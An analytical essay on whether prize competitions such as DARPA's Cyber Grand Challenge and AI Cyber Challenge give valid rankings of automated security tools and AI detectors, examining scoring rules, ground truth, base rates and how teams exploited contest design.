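# Prize competitions as tests of AI security detectors, and what the Cyber Grand Challenge precedent supports

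## The argument from precedent and its terms

In a head-to-head prize competition, an organiser sets several tools the same task, scores them by a common rule and pays the makers of the best ones. Governments hold such contests to find out what a technology can do, and sometimes to help decide what to buy. The best-known example in computer security is the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US military, ran it from 2014 to 2016.

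The Cyber Grand Challenge looks like a precedent for using contests to judge another kind of product, detectors, which label files, network traffic or events as malicious or benign. Many detectors now rely on machine learning, and buyers have trouble checking what the makers promise. A scored contest seems to provide that check, and the US Navy has already ranked commercial AI detectors for prize money in its AI ATAC challenges. Whether buyers should trust the scores depends on several separate claims that are easy to confuse.

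### Other ways to choose a detector

In a vendor trial, a buyer installs a product on its own network for a few weeks and observes how it performs. This tests the product on the inputs the buyer cares about, which no contest can match. But products tried in different months are exposed to different traffic, and often nobody knows for certain which files were malicious. A test laboratory's certificate records that a product met a particular standard on a particular date, but certificates usually don't rank the products that passed.

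A public benchmark comes closer to a contest, since it is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can run at any time. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) has over 10,000 test items for AI models, including hacking puzzles, simulated networks and knowledge questions. Its developers found that a model that knew about security could not necessarily attack or defend, so even within one field a good score on one kind of task may be a poor guide to performance on another. Another weakness of public tasks is that tool developers can practise on them. The organiser of a prize competition can keep the inputs hidden until the test and run every tool on the same machines.

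### Prizes under US law

In a prize competition, a federal agency announces a problem, members of the public submit solutions and the agency pays for the best, according to the General Services Administration's guide *Prize competitions*. With a contract, the agency instead picks an organisation first and pays it as the work proceeds. A prize rewards work that entrants have already done, and the losers bear their own costs.

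Agencies draw their general power to run prize competitions from a law that Congress passed in 2010 and amended in 2017. It is section 3719 of title 15 of the US Code, reproduced in govinfo's *Prize competitions*. An agency must publish a notice stating who may enter, how much the prize is worth and on what basis it will select a winner. It must then appoint judges who have no financial interest in any entrant. The agency's head must approve any competition that pays out more than $1 million, and a prize above $50 million requires 30 days' notice to Congress. The statute gives Challenge.gov as an example of where to post notices, but active competitions now appear on USA.gov, whose page *Other challenges from the federal government* says that a public archive holds those from before 2026. Some agencies also have separate prize powers under other laws, which section 3719 does not affect.

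Two provisions limit what a prize result can show about how products rank. Congress authorised prizes "to stimulate innovation", and the section does not require an agency to show that its winner would also do best in use. An agency has to announce its basis for choosing a winner, but it can use any basis suited to its mission. The law also restricts cash prizes to US citizens, permanent residents and companies with their main place of business in the United States, so the best entrant may not be the best tool on the market. Agencies' experience with prizes provides little of the missing evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) noted that information on how well federal prizes work was limited, even as agencies used them more.

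The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is running a detection prize, officially listed as the *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026), and took entries from 8 September to 14 October 2026. Entrants build algorithms that look for signs of a biological threat in environmental metagenomic data, the mixed genetic sequences of everything living in a sample of air, water or soil. DHS wants programs that do more than match sequences against libraries of known organisms. The prizes total $999,990, ten dollars below the amount that would require approval from the agency's head. Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026) reports that DHS named eight finalists on 17 November. Each receives up to $10,000, and up to three will advance to the last stage, where the grand prize is up to $450,000.

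Camden (2026), in *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*, describes the stages as a review of proposals, the development of prototypes and a "final blinded validation". Only the last stage resembles a head-to-head test on hidden inputs. DHS cut the field to eight based on written proposals, so a good algorithm with a weak proposal would have been eliminated before anyone ran it. The final test also depends on how its inputs are produced. For another 2026 prize, on tracing biological agents to their source, DARPA planned to run entrants' software in a government-controlled environment, on data that a national laboratory had prepared to mimic realistic scenarios. Even if every entrant received the same data, the data might not match real cases well.

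### The demand for comparisons in 2026

Pressure to buy AI-powered defences rose sharply in the summer of 2026. On 27 August more than 100 companies and other bodies published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warning that attackers with AI would soon become far more numerous and skilled. Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, along with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. A week later OpenAI said that more than 150 organisations backed the call.

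The signatories want governments to provide capable defensive AI to hospitals, water utilities and local authorities. They ask security companies to test defences continuously against the most capable AI, and to measure progress by how many organisations have protection, how fast defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work. These are reasonable measures of outcomes, but they are little help to a water utility that must choose between two products before any attack has happened, and the letter gives no method for making that choice.

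The US Army faced a harder version of the problem in the same month. Through a pilot programme, Project Griffin, it sought AI agents that take in feeds from its network sensors and carry out defensive actions themselves. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* that the agents must tell real threats from false alarms and keep a complete record of what they do. Administrators must be able to adjust how confident an agent has to be before it acts, halt its pending actions within seconds and undo others. Officials also worried about running costs and about attackers breaking into the agents.

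The Army received more than 100 submissions. In October it announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot totaling $2.6 million. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) gives these figures but does not explain how the Army compared the submissions. The Army could have sent every candidate the same recorded traffic and counted the errors.

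### Detectors and their errors

A signature-based detector matches inputs against stored patterns of known attacks. An ML-based detector uses a model trained on examples, so it may recognise a malicious file that matches no stored pattern. That ability is its main selling point, but outsiders have had little means of checking it. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges and Oesch (2020) complained of a lack of scientific testing of commercial detectors, especially those whose makers claim accuracy on previously unseen files.

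To score a detector of either kind, a tester needs the ground truth, meaning the correct label of each test input. *Assembling a Cyber Range* (2022), an account of the facility behind the Navy's challenges, describes the basic experiment, in which the tester gives the tool a file already known to be malicious or benign and records the tool's decision. Even this requires some interpretation, because some of the Navy's entrants blocked a file from running, others sent a warning and others quarantined it, and all of these had to count as the same answer.

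Suppose a tester shows a detector 100 files, 20 of them malicious, with these results:

| | Detector flags the file | Detector lets the file pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign files | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Suppose a detector screens 100 inputs, 20 of them malicious, and flags 16 of the malicious inputs and 8 of the benign ones. Recall is the share of malicious inputs that it flags, 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, 8 out of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious, 16 out of 24, or about 67%. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are malicious, 20%.

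The tester chooses the base rate. In *AI ATAC 1* (2023), the evaluation from the Navy's first challenge, half of the 100,000 files were malicious. Recall is calculated only from the malicious files and the false positive rate only from the benign ones, so adding more benign files of the same kind would barely change either. Precision depends on both groups and would fall, even though the detector had not changed.

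A tool can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another. Bridges and Oesch tested four commercial products and found near-perfect precision, meaning that an alert was almost certainly right, but low recall. In their test, 37% of the malware escaped detection, including every polyglot file (a file valid in more than one format at once), so the absence of an alert was much weaker evidence that a file was safe.

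A mirrored workload is a single stream or set of inputs that the organiser copies to every competing tool. A ranking of tools is valid if it reflects differences that will recur in the use it is meant to guide. Mirroring makes a contest fair to the entrants, but it is not enough to make the ranking valid.

Part of the gap is due to chance, which a larger test can reduce. If a tester draws 20 malicious files at random and the detector's true recall is 80%, the measured recall will typically be off by about nine percentage points (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20)). With 50,000 malicious files, the typical error drops to about 0.2 points. But a larger sample only measures more precisely how well the tools do on the kind of file sampled, which doesn't help users who mostly receive other kinds.

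### The four premises

Chris Ward, a retired US Navy commander, makes a practical case for contests of this kind in OODA Loop's *Can Prize Challenges Help The DoD Find Autonomous Cybersecurity AI Solutions?*. Entrants get to test their products in a government environment against their competitors, and a good result can lead to further contracts for larger missions. Ward does not mention the Cyber Grand Challenge. The argument that runs from that contest to AI detectors is a reconstruction, and Ward should not be held to it. It has four premises:

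1. The Cyber Grand Challenge ranked its entrants validly.
2. It did so because the entrants faced identical inputs under an automated score.
3. Organisers can put AI detectors in the same position.
4. A ranking on those inputs holds for the inputs that users meet.

If all four are true, an agency can learn which detector will serve its users best by holding a contest on the same plan.

The first premise is about the order of finish, but a contest can succeed without ranking its entrants correctly. When DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013, with a first prize of $2 million, its programme manager Mike Walker hoped for a revolution like the one that DARPA's earlier vehicle races had begun in self-driving cars. A single entrant that repaired flaws at machine speed would have been major progress towards that goal. For the ranking to be valid as well, the gaps between entrants would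 have to be larger than luck could explain, and a second contest on new software should produce much the same order. Judging validity would also require specifying what the ranking was meant to guide, because a ranking can be valid for one use and not for another.

The second premise is a causal claim, so it needs more evidence than the first. It requires that the inputs really were identical, which is not obvious because DARPA modelled the contest on "Capture the Flag" tournaments, where hackers compete against one another. If an entrant's inputs depend on what its rivals do, two entrants may face different tests. The premise also requires that identical inputs and automated scoring, rather than some other feature of the event, made the ranking trustworthy. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the contest's data, records other features that might explain it. The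 systems worked on software they had never seen, inside an isolated network, on an operating system that the organisers had built for the purpose. Perhaps the unfamiliar software made the ranking trustworthy. If so, a detector contest that copied the mirroring and the scoreboard, but used files the entrants might already know, would lack the feature that mattered.

The third premise concerns engineering rather than history. Every detector must be able to take in the same workload in the same form, the organiser must be able to turn each response into a comparable verdict, and the labels must be right. The entrants in the Cyber Grand Challenge were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and repair software flaws without human help, and a computer can check much of that work by running the software. But running a file does not always reveal whether it is malicious, so someone has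 to establish the label beforehand, and any mistakes in labelling will make the score less accurate. The premise is even harder to meet with agents of the sort the Army wants, because an agent that blocks a connection changes the traffic it will see next, so two agents that start on the same workload may end up facing different ones.

The fourth premise would most simply be true if the test distribution, the mix of inputs from which the organiser draws the test, matched the mix that users meet. Otherwise, the better detector would have to be better on every kind of input, so that the mix made no difference to the order. Suppose detector A catches 90% of malicious programs and 50% of malicious documents, while detector B catches 70% of the programs and 80% of the documents. In a test where programs make up 80% of the malware and documents the rest, A wins with a recall of 82% against 72%.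 At an office where programs make up only 30% of the malware, B wins with 77% against 62%. The order reverses even though both detectors received the same files and the scoring involved no human judgement. The order can also change over time as attackers change their methods, or if entrants have tuned their detectors to the test, which means gaining score from features of the test inputs that the inputs in use do not share.

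The premises can fail independently, with different consequences. If the Cyber Grand Challenge ranked its entrants badly, the precedent would not support a contest for detectors, but that contest might still be valid on evidence of its own. A failure of the fourth premise would be more serious, because an agency that relied on the contest's scores could buy the wrong detector even if the first three premises were true.

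## What the Cyber Grand Challenge measured

The Cyber Grand Challenge consisted of two contests with different rules. DARPA held a qualifier in June 2015 to choose the finalists and a final in August 2016 to decide the winner and award the prizes. The second premise depends on identical inputs, which the qualifier had but the final did not.

In both events, a cyber reasoning system received binaries, which are compiled programs without their source code. Each binary provided a small network service that its author had written for the contest, and it contained at least one deliberate flaw. The system had to return a repaired version, called a replacement binary, and a proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrates a flaw by triggering it. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe how they and the other organisers scored this work. For each service they multiplied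 three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability measured how well the replacement program still did its job, security measured how well it resisted attack, and evaluation measured whether the entrant found a working attack. Security alone would have been a poor measure, because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. The organisers multiplied the three scores so that excelling at one task would not be enough to win.

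### The qualifier

In the qualifier, every entrant received the same 131 unfamiliar binaries and had 24 hours to work on them without human help. Only the latest valid submission for each service counted, according to DARPA's *Event FAQ*. The organisers published an encrypted record of the services they would leave out of the ranking, so they could later show that they hadn't chosen those services after seeing the results.

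Availability was the lower of two scores, functionality and performance. For functionality, the organisers ran automated tests supplied by the program's author and counted how many the replacement passed. For performance, they took the largest of three overheads: the extra memory, the extra processor time and a quarter of the extra file size. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a guide for entrants, defines an overhead as the replacement's figure divided by the reference version's figure, minus one. For example, a replacement that needed 12 seconds of processor time where the reference needed 10 had an overhead of 20%. An overhead of up to 10% did not reduce the performance score. Beyond that, the score fell faster than in proportion to the overhead and reached zero at 100%.

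To test security, the organisers ran against each replacement both reference attacks from the program's author and consensus attacks from the entrants.

security = 1 + ½ × (reference + consensus)

Here, reference is the share of the author's attacks that the replacement stopped. Consensus is 1 if the replacement stopped every entrant's attack and 0 if any succeeded. A replacement that stopped one of two reference attacks but fell to a rival's attack would score 1 + ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 1.25. If it stopped none of the author's attacks, its whole security score was 0. The organisers added this rule to discourage collusion. Anyone could enter online, so a team might have registered several fake teams, had them submit attacks that only it knew how to stop, and gained credit for security it hadn't provided.

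Evaluation was 2 if the entrant's own proof of vulnerability worked on the original binary and 1 if it didn't.

This was a mirrored workload, even though entrants supplied some of the attacks. A rival's new attack could reduce a replacement's security score from 2 to 1.5, but the organisers also ran that attack against everyone else's replacement. It was the part of the Cyber Grand Challenge that most resembled a test in which every detector receives the same files.

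But DARPA used the qualifier only to pick finalists, which is easier than ranking every entrant. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), by the finalist team that built Mechanical Phish, reports that seven of more than a hundred participants went through. In its rules, DARPA (2014) planned to pay $750,000 to each finalist that had entered without DARPA funding, whatever its position. The only boundary that mattered was between seventh and eighth place. A contest can make that cut quite well even if it can't tell the third-best entrant from the fourth.

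### The final

The seven finalists played 96 rounds in a little over nine hours on 4 August 2016, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. First prize was $2 million, second $1 million and third $750,000. The rules in DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016) allowed only the referees and DARPA's programme manager to enter the isolated area on stage where the systems ran. During the day the organisers introduced 82 challenge sets, each made up of one or more binaries for a single service.

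All seven systems started with the same binaries for each service, but they soon faced different conditions. A system could install a replacement, study its rivals' replacements and send a different attack to each rival. One system might be running the original program while six rivals attacked it, and another might be running a repaired version that no rival knew how to attack. The inputs they received differed even between systems that made the same choices, because no system had to defend against itself. Mechanical Phish made more successful attacks than any other finalist, so it had an easier set of opponents than the other six.

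The organisers kept the three-part formula but changed every part. Performance now included elapsed time as well as processor time, and the free overhead fell from 10% to 5%. Availability dropped to zero for one round whenever a system replaced a service. The other two terms became:

security = 2 if no rival's attack succeeded in that round, otherwise 1

evaluation = 1 + (number of rivals successfully attacked ÷ 6)

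A system's total was the sum of its scores across all services and rounds. The organisers dropped the reference attacks because they expected systems to keep changing their programs, and an author's prepared attack would probably not work on a changed program.

Price and colleagues compare four simple strategies, all with perfect availability. They imagine only one rival in the final, which does nothing. Their figures exclude the round that a system loses when it installs a replacement.

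| Strategy | Qualifier | Final | Idle rival's score in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 |
| Defence only | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Offence only | 1 × 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

An entrant that did nothing scored zero in the qualifier, because the challenge authors' attacks worked on the original programs. In the final, doing nothing scored 2, half the maximum, as long as no rival found an attack. Offence alone earned nothing in the qualifier, but in the final it was as good as a balanced strategy, at least against a rival that couldn't copy the attack and send it back.

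In a conference talk, Shellphish (2016) worked through an example with three services. In the first round, nobody attacks, and the system scores 2 on each service, for a total of 6. In the second round, rivals break into the first service, but the system also attacks all six rivals there, so it scores 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. It scores 0 on the second service, which it is replacing, and 2 on the third, for a total of 4. In the third round, only three of its attacks succeed, so it scores 1.5 on the first service. The replacement for the second service has an availability of 0.8, so it scores 0.8 × 2 × 1 = 1.6. The system would have scored more by leaving the flaw in the second service alone if no rival was ever going to attack it.

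### Checking attacks and repeating scores

No general method can determine whether a program is free of flaws, which makes it hard to score a security contest. Mike Walker, the programme manager, raised this problem in a 2013 presentation and proposed having the entrants test one another's work, since software can check whether an attack succeeds. In the qualifier, a proof of vulnerability had to crash the program in a way typical of memory corruption. The final required one of two harder proofs. An entrant could crash the program with pre-agreed values in two processor registers, which showed that the attacker had control, or read four consecutive bytes from a secret page of memory whose contents changed every time the program started.

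These checks made ground truth much easier to establish than it is for detectors. They were almost impossible to pass by accident, though one team sent random guesses at the secret bytes, one of which was correct. The functionality tests were equally mechanical, since each included the logic for deciding whether the program had responded correctly.

However, only a successful attack was conclusive. If all the attacks failed, the program might be secure, or the attackers might not have been good enough. Every challenge set in the final contained a flaw that its author knew how to exploit, but the finalists proved a vulnerability in only 20 of the 82. In the other 62, a program with its flaw intact got the same security score as a perfectly repaired one. The challenge authors also did not know about every flaw in their programs. *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) quotes a message from Chris Eagle,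 one of the organisers, reporting that at least five of the 20 contained flaws that nobody had planted.

The organisers worked hard to make the scores reproducible, so that the same submissions in the same round should always produce the same result. All the randomness available to the programs and attacks came from a pseudorandom number generator with a known seed, so they could repeat it exactly. Timing was much harder to control. Some services finished so quickly that small differences in operating system scheduling or network behaviour produced large differences in elapsed time. The organisers got repeatable timings only after they moved the contest's infrastructure to a different operating system, FreeBSD, and carefully tuned it. Where they couldn't make a measurement steady enough, they changed the scoring to limit its effect.

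Some variation remained even when all seven systems were running identical binaries. Team Shellphish looked at the availability scores for the first round of each service, before anyone could have installed a replacement. The scores should have been identical, but the averages ranged from 0.9985 for Jima, the University of Idaho team's system, to 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish.

The final was close enough that a difference of 1.6 percentage points could have changed who came second. Suppose the disparity lasted all day, and the runner-up, Xandra, had drawn the worst average while Mechanical Phish drew the best. Scaling their totals accordingly gives Mechanical Phish about 258,600 points and Xandra about 258,100, which reverses second and third place and moves $250,000 from one team to the other. If the winner, Mayhem, had drawn the worst average and Xandra the best, Mayhem would still have won,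 with about 265,900 points to Xandra's 262,400.

Services on the same machine also interfered with one another, so a system's score for one service sometimes depended partly on what another was doing. When Mechanical Phish installed one replacement in round 39, the measured performance of all its earlier replacements dropped sharply for two rounds. It responded by withdrawing them all, which caused more downtime and brought the flaws back. Two other teams told Team Shellphish about similar trouble.

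Outsiders can repeat only some of the scoring. In *DARPA CGC Recap*, Eagle (2017) confirmed that the public release lacked the code for the full performance measurements. He wrote that most of the successful attacks can be replayed on public software, although some depend on details of the processors used in the final.

### How the entrants played the rules

A service scored zero in the round it was replaced, so early repairs could lose more points than they saved. On the final's scale, where availability ran from 0 to 100, an unattacked service earned 200 points a round and a successfully attacked one earned 100. A replacement therefore lost 200 points at once and then saved 100 in every round when an attack would otherwise have worked. Repairing services in advance raised a team's score only if they would otherwise have suffered, on average, more than two rounds of successful attacks each.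 If rivals could attack 70% of the services, each of those had to be under attack for about three rounds. If they could attack only 24% (20 out of 82), the figure rises to more than eight rounds. Both figures assume the repairs had no side effects.

Team Shellphish had assumed 70% because entrants had crashed roughly that share of programs in the qualifier. But a crash wasn't enough in the final. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in over 40 binaries and produced only 15 exploits. It replaced almost every program it could and lost around 17,000 points to downtime. Its attacks can't have made up for that loss, because it captured 402 flags (the team's term for successful attacks on individual rivals), each worth at most a sixth of 200 points, for a total of at most about 13,400 points.

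The team used the contest's data to recalculate its score under other strategies. The team assumed that once an attack had worked on any competitor, it would also have worked on an unrepaired Mechanical Phish for as long as the service stayed in play. Mechanical Phish had come third with 254,452 points. If it had never replaced any services, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had replaced each service only after attacking rivals there, it would have scored 271,506, about 1,460 points more than the winner. A system that connected to the contest and then did nothing would have scored 255,678 and come third.

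These are estimates, because rivals might have behaved differently, and some may have held back attacks that no longer worked on anyone. Even so, they make it hard to believe that the final ranked the systems by technical ability. Mechanical Phish used the same technology in all of its replays except the last, and the decision about when to install repairs moved it between first place and third.

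Availability scoring had another unintended effect. The organisers wanted entrants to fix the particular flaw in each program, so they penalised extra memory and processor time to discourage generic defences, which make many kinds of flaw harder to exploit without removing any. But the programs were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce the score to zero. To soften the penalty, the organisers padded every binary with an embedded PDF document and a calculation that read through it, neither of which the service needed to work.

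Teams could discover during the test sessions that they could safely delete the padding. If a program uses 100 units of memory and 20 are padding, an entrant can delete the padding, add a generic defence that uses 20 units and show no overhead. Many of the replacement programs in the final used fewer resources than the originals. This is a clear case of tuning to the test, since software outside the contest doesn't come with a PDF that a defender can delete to offset the overhead of a defence.

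The organisers had tried to prevent such gaming by not telling entrants exactly how they measured performance, but this didn't protect the padding. Entrants had to infer the measurements from practice sessions. Price and colleagues came to regard the secrecy as a mistake, because some teams modelled the measurements wrongly and made poor decisions as a result.

One team planted a decoy in most of its replacement programs. The decoy was a simple buffer overflow, a flaw where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and it was easy to find and exploit in an ordinary laboratory setup. But the program checked which processor it was running on, and on the machines used in the final it never reached the flawed code, so rivals' attacks on the flaw failed. Wiens (2017), in *CGC Wrapup Video*, identifies the system as Rubeus and says that teams fell for the decoy on multiple occasions.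 It was an effective defence under the rules, and real defenders use decoys too, but this one relied on knowing the contest's exact hardware and worked on automated opponents that had no human to notice something odd.

Another team added an endless loop to its attacks. After an attack scored, the loop kept the victim's processor busy, which could slow the victim's other services and lower their availability. The organisers did not measure whether this affected the results.

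The network filter was the part of the contest closest to a detector. Each system could write rules for a device that inspected the traffic to its services and could block or alter it. A system would have lost security points if its filter missed an attack, and would have failed functionality tests if the filter blocked legitimate traffic. The score therefore reflected both kinds of detection error, but it combined them with everything else and gave no separate figure for recall or false positives.

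The Cyber Grand Challenge provides almost no evidence about how to rank detectors, because its entrants did hardly any detecting. Only two of the seven teams used filters. The organisers timed the filters by elapsed time, and most teams that couldn't predict the penalty decided not to use them. Installing new rules also meant a round of downtime. The organisers had instead expected teams to move too much of their computation into the filters. The few rules that teams wrote were very simple and cut off connections containing data that looked like a reference to the secret memory page. These rules matched a stored pattern that existed only in the contest.

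### How Mayhem kept its lead

Mayhem, the system from the security company ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points, 8,006 ahead of Xandra, even though it broke down around the middle of the contest. It captured 185 of its 187 flags in the first 49 rounds. In Vamosi's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast that ForAllSecure produced, team members recall noticing that Mayhem had stopped sending traffic and asking DARPA whether they could restart it. Walker refused, because neither the hardware nor the contest's infrastructure had failed and the rules required the systems to run on their own. The team never established the cause, but its best guess was that Mayhem had fallen behind in processing incoming data and was submitting answers for rounds that had ended.

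By then Mayhem had a large lead. DARPA's commentators put it at 10,000 points in round 60, and it shrank by only about a fifth in the remaining rounds. Alex Rebert, the team's leader, explains that being idle was a good strategy under the scoring system. Most of Mayhem's services were still running the original binaries, which by definition had full functionality and no overhead, and Mayhem was no longer losing rounds to replacing them. Its security score also held up, because rivals had working attacks for so few services. Rebert also suspected that Mayhem's inactivity had left rivals with fewer attacks to copy.

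The early lead was real. In the first 49 rounds Mayhem broke into 10 challenge sets, more than any rival, and only Mechanical Phish captured more flags. Team Shellphish thought that Mayhem might have dominated the contest if it had kept running, in which case its score understates its ability. Yet over the whole day, Mayhem was sixth of the seven in flags captured, and it was also sixth when the systems are ordered by how seldom rivals broke into their services:

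| System | Final score | Flags captured, first 49 rounds | Flags captured, whole final | Times a service lost a round to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 185 | 187 | 160 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 66 | 214 | 61 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 206 | 402 | 68 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 154 | 265 | 87 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 59 | 392 | 104 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 20 | 22 | 189 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 101 | 210 | 127 |

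Mechanical Phish captured more than twice as many flags as Mayhem and lost fewer than half as many rounds to attack, but finished 15,590 points behind. Availability explains most of the gap. A system that interfered with its services as little as possible started with a large advantage, which others could overcome only with considerable success in attack or defence.

### What the order of finish supports

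The Cyber Grand Challenge's scores were fairly close to repeatable, but repeatability doesn't make a ranking valid. Rerunning the scoring only repeats the measurements and arithmetic on one day's submissions. Testing whether Mayhem would beat Xandra from a fresh start, or on different software, would take a second contest, and DARPA never held one (its later AI Cyber Challenge had different tasks and rules).

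Security specialists raised the same doubt at the time. On the Dailydave mailing list, dave (2017) asked whether there was any real difference between the competitors, or whether the final score was essentially noise with respect to what people cared about. The winner's margin was too large for the known timing disparities to explain, so "noise" is a little too strong for that result. It reasonably describes some of the gaps lower in the ranking, such as the 1,097 points between Galactica and Jima, which is less than half a percent of either score.

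The larger problem is that the right ranking depends on the use. Somebody who wants to find exploitable flaws would probably prefer Mechanical Phish, which succeeded against 15 challenge sets, to Mayhem, which succeeded against 11. For defence, the runner-up might be the better choice. Its developers report in *Xandra* (2018) that it placed first in security, second in availability and fourth in evaluation. Mayhem scored the most points under a particular formula that no buyer has as a goal.

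Results didn't transfer reliably even from the contest's qualifier to its final. Before the final, Team Shellphish tested its repairs on binaries from the qualifier and found that fewer than 2% broke a program or slowed it unacceptably. In the final it had to withdraw 17 of 78 repairs (22%) for those reasons, though interference between services may account for some of these. Moving to real software would have been a much bigger change, because the contest's operating system had only seven system calls, the basic requests that a program can make of it. Team Shellphish said that its system, Mechanical Phish, would need significant engineering before real-world use. Most of the flaws that the finalists proved were overflows of the stack, a region of memory that programs use for temporary data. Eagle counted only one legitimate success against the heap, the other main region.

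DARPA still showed what it set out to show. Seven systems found, exploited and repaired flaws in unfamiliar programs for nine hours without human help, and that achievement doesn't depend on the order in which they finished. The prizes were also fair, in that DARPA had announced the formula's main terms in 2014 and applied them to everyone. But the first premise requires that the systems would finish in the same order if the contest were repeated, and the evidence for that is weak for first place and close to absent for the rest.

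The second premise is even weaker, because the final's inputs weren't identical and so identical inputs couldn't have made its ranking valid. The qualifier is a better model for a detector contest. Every entrant received the same programs and faced the same attacks, and an entrant that did nothing scored zero. That zero depended on the reference attacks, which ensured that entrants lost points for every flaw they missed, whether or not a rival had found it. A detector contest would need equally reliable labels for its malicious and benign files.

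## What the AI Cyber Challenge scores show about capability

DARPA held a second contest for cyber reasoning systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Its final avoided the main fault of the Cyber Grand Challenge final, which was that each system faced different attackers. All seven finalists received the same software, no system attacked another, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on large language models (LLMs). The final order should be a good guide to which systems were most capable if identical inputs and a common scoring formula are enough to make a ranking valid.

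### The design of the final

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the final. The group includes members of three finalist teams, one of them the winning team, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest. They had access to the contest's database and the code of all seven systems.

The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help on 48 scored projects. The organisers had made these projects from 24 real open-source programs in C and Java and planted 63 flaws in them. In 16 projects, a flaw could be anywhere in the code. In the other 32, the organisers supplied a change to the program and counted only flaws that the change introduced or exposed.

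The AI Cyber Challenge used real programs, whereas the Cyber Grand Challenge used purpose-built services. An LLM may have seen a real program's known flaws during training, so it could recall an answer instead of working it out. The organisers therefore wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post by the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, looks at how they inserted flaws into its code. The rules in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) also barred teams from comparing the contest's code with the public version or searching it for signs of the organisers' authorship. Even so, some planted flaws were conspicuous. A few were backdoors that, unlike accidental flaws, carried a "flag" label, as in hacking games, and a system could repair them by deleting them.

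Systems could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | What it had to do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | Crash the program reliably | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | Remove a flaw without breaking the program | 3 to 6 |
| Alert assessment | Judge whether a reported flaw was real | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Link findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Proofs, patches and assessments lost value steadily, reaching half by the deadline. To discourage guessing, the organisers multiplied each project's total by an accuracy multiplier:

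accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of a system's submissions on that project that counted as accurate. The penalty grows faster as r falls. A system loses 0.01% of its points at r = 0.9, about 6% at 0.5, and 13% at 0.4.

A patch had to stop every known attack on a flaw, including attacks that rivals had found. *AIxCC finals* (2025), a preview of the contest by the runner-up, Trail of Bits, notes that a team could therefore reduce a rival's accuracy by finding an attack that got past the rival's patch. But every team's patches faced the same attacks, as in the Cyber Grand Challenge's qualifier.

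### Stability and the final order

The table combines the final scores with spending and pre-penalty totals from the winning team's report, by Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*.

| Team | Before accuracy penalty | Final score | Part of final score from Java | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 393.2 | 392.8 | 122.1 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 220.0 | 219.4 | 63.8 | $39,600 |
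| Theori | 227.0 | 210.7 | 106.3 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 167.2 | 153.7 | 53.5 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 136.0 | 135.9 | 38.3 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.4 | 105.0 | 29.7 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 10.7 | 9.6 | 0.0 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta won with 79% more points than Trail of Bits. It built most of that lead late in the contest, after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. The final had seven phases, and the logs show no activity from Trail of Bits' system after the third or from Theori's after the fourth. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the ranking. Several of them belong to Team Atlanta, but they have little reason to invent this explanation, because it makes the team's technology look less dominant than the score does.

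The Java projects offer a fairer comparison of technique because the organisers released almost all of the Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. On Java, Team Atlanta led its nearest rival, which was Theori and not Trail of Bits, by only 15%. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a fault kept Team Atlanta's system from working on one of the Java programs.

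A single bug could also make a team's score greatly understate its ability. By Kim and colleagues' count, 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 flaws, two fewer than the winner. It finished sixth because a fault in the code that submitted its patches left it with 14.2 points for patches. Trail of Bits earned 1.93 patch points for every point it earned from proofs. At that rate, 42-b3yond-6ug would have earned about 135 points for patches and come second with roughly 226, but there is no way to know whether its patches were that good.

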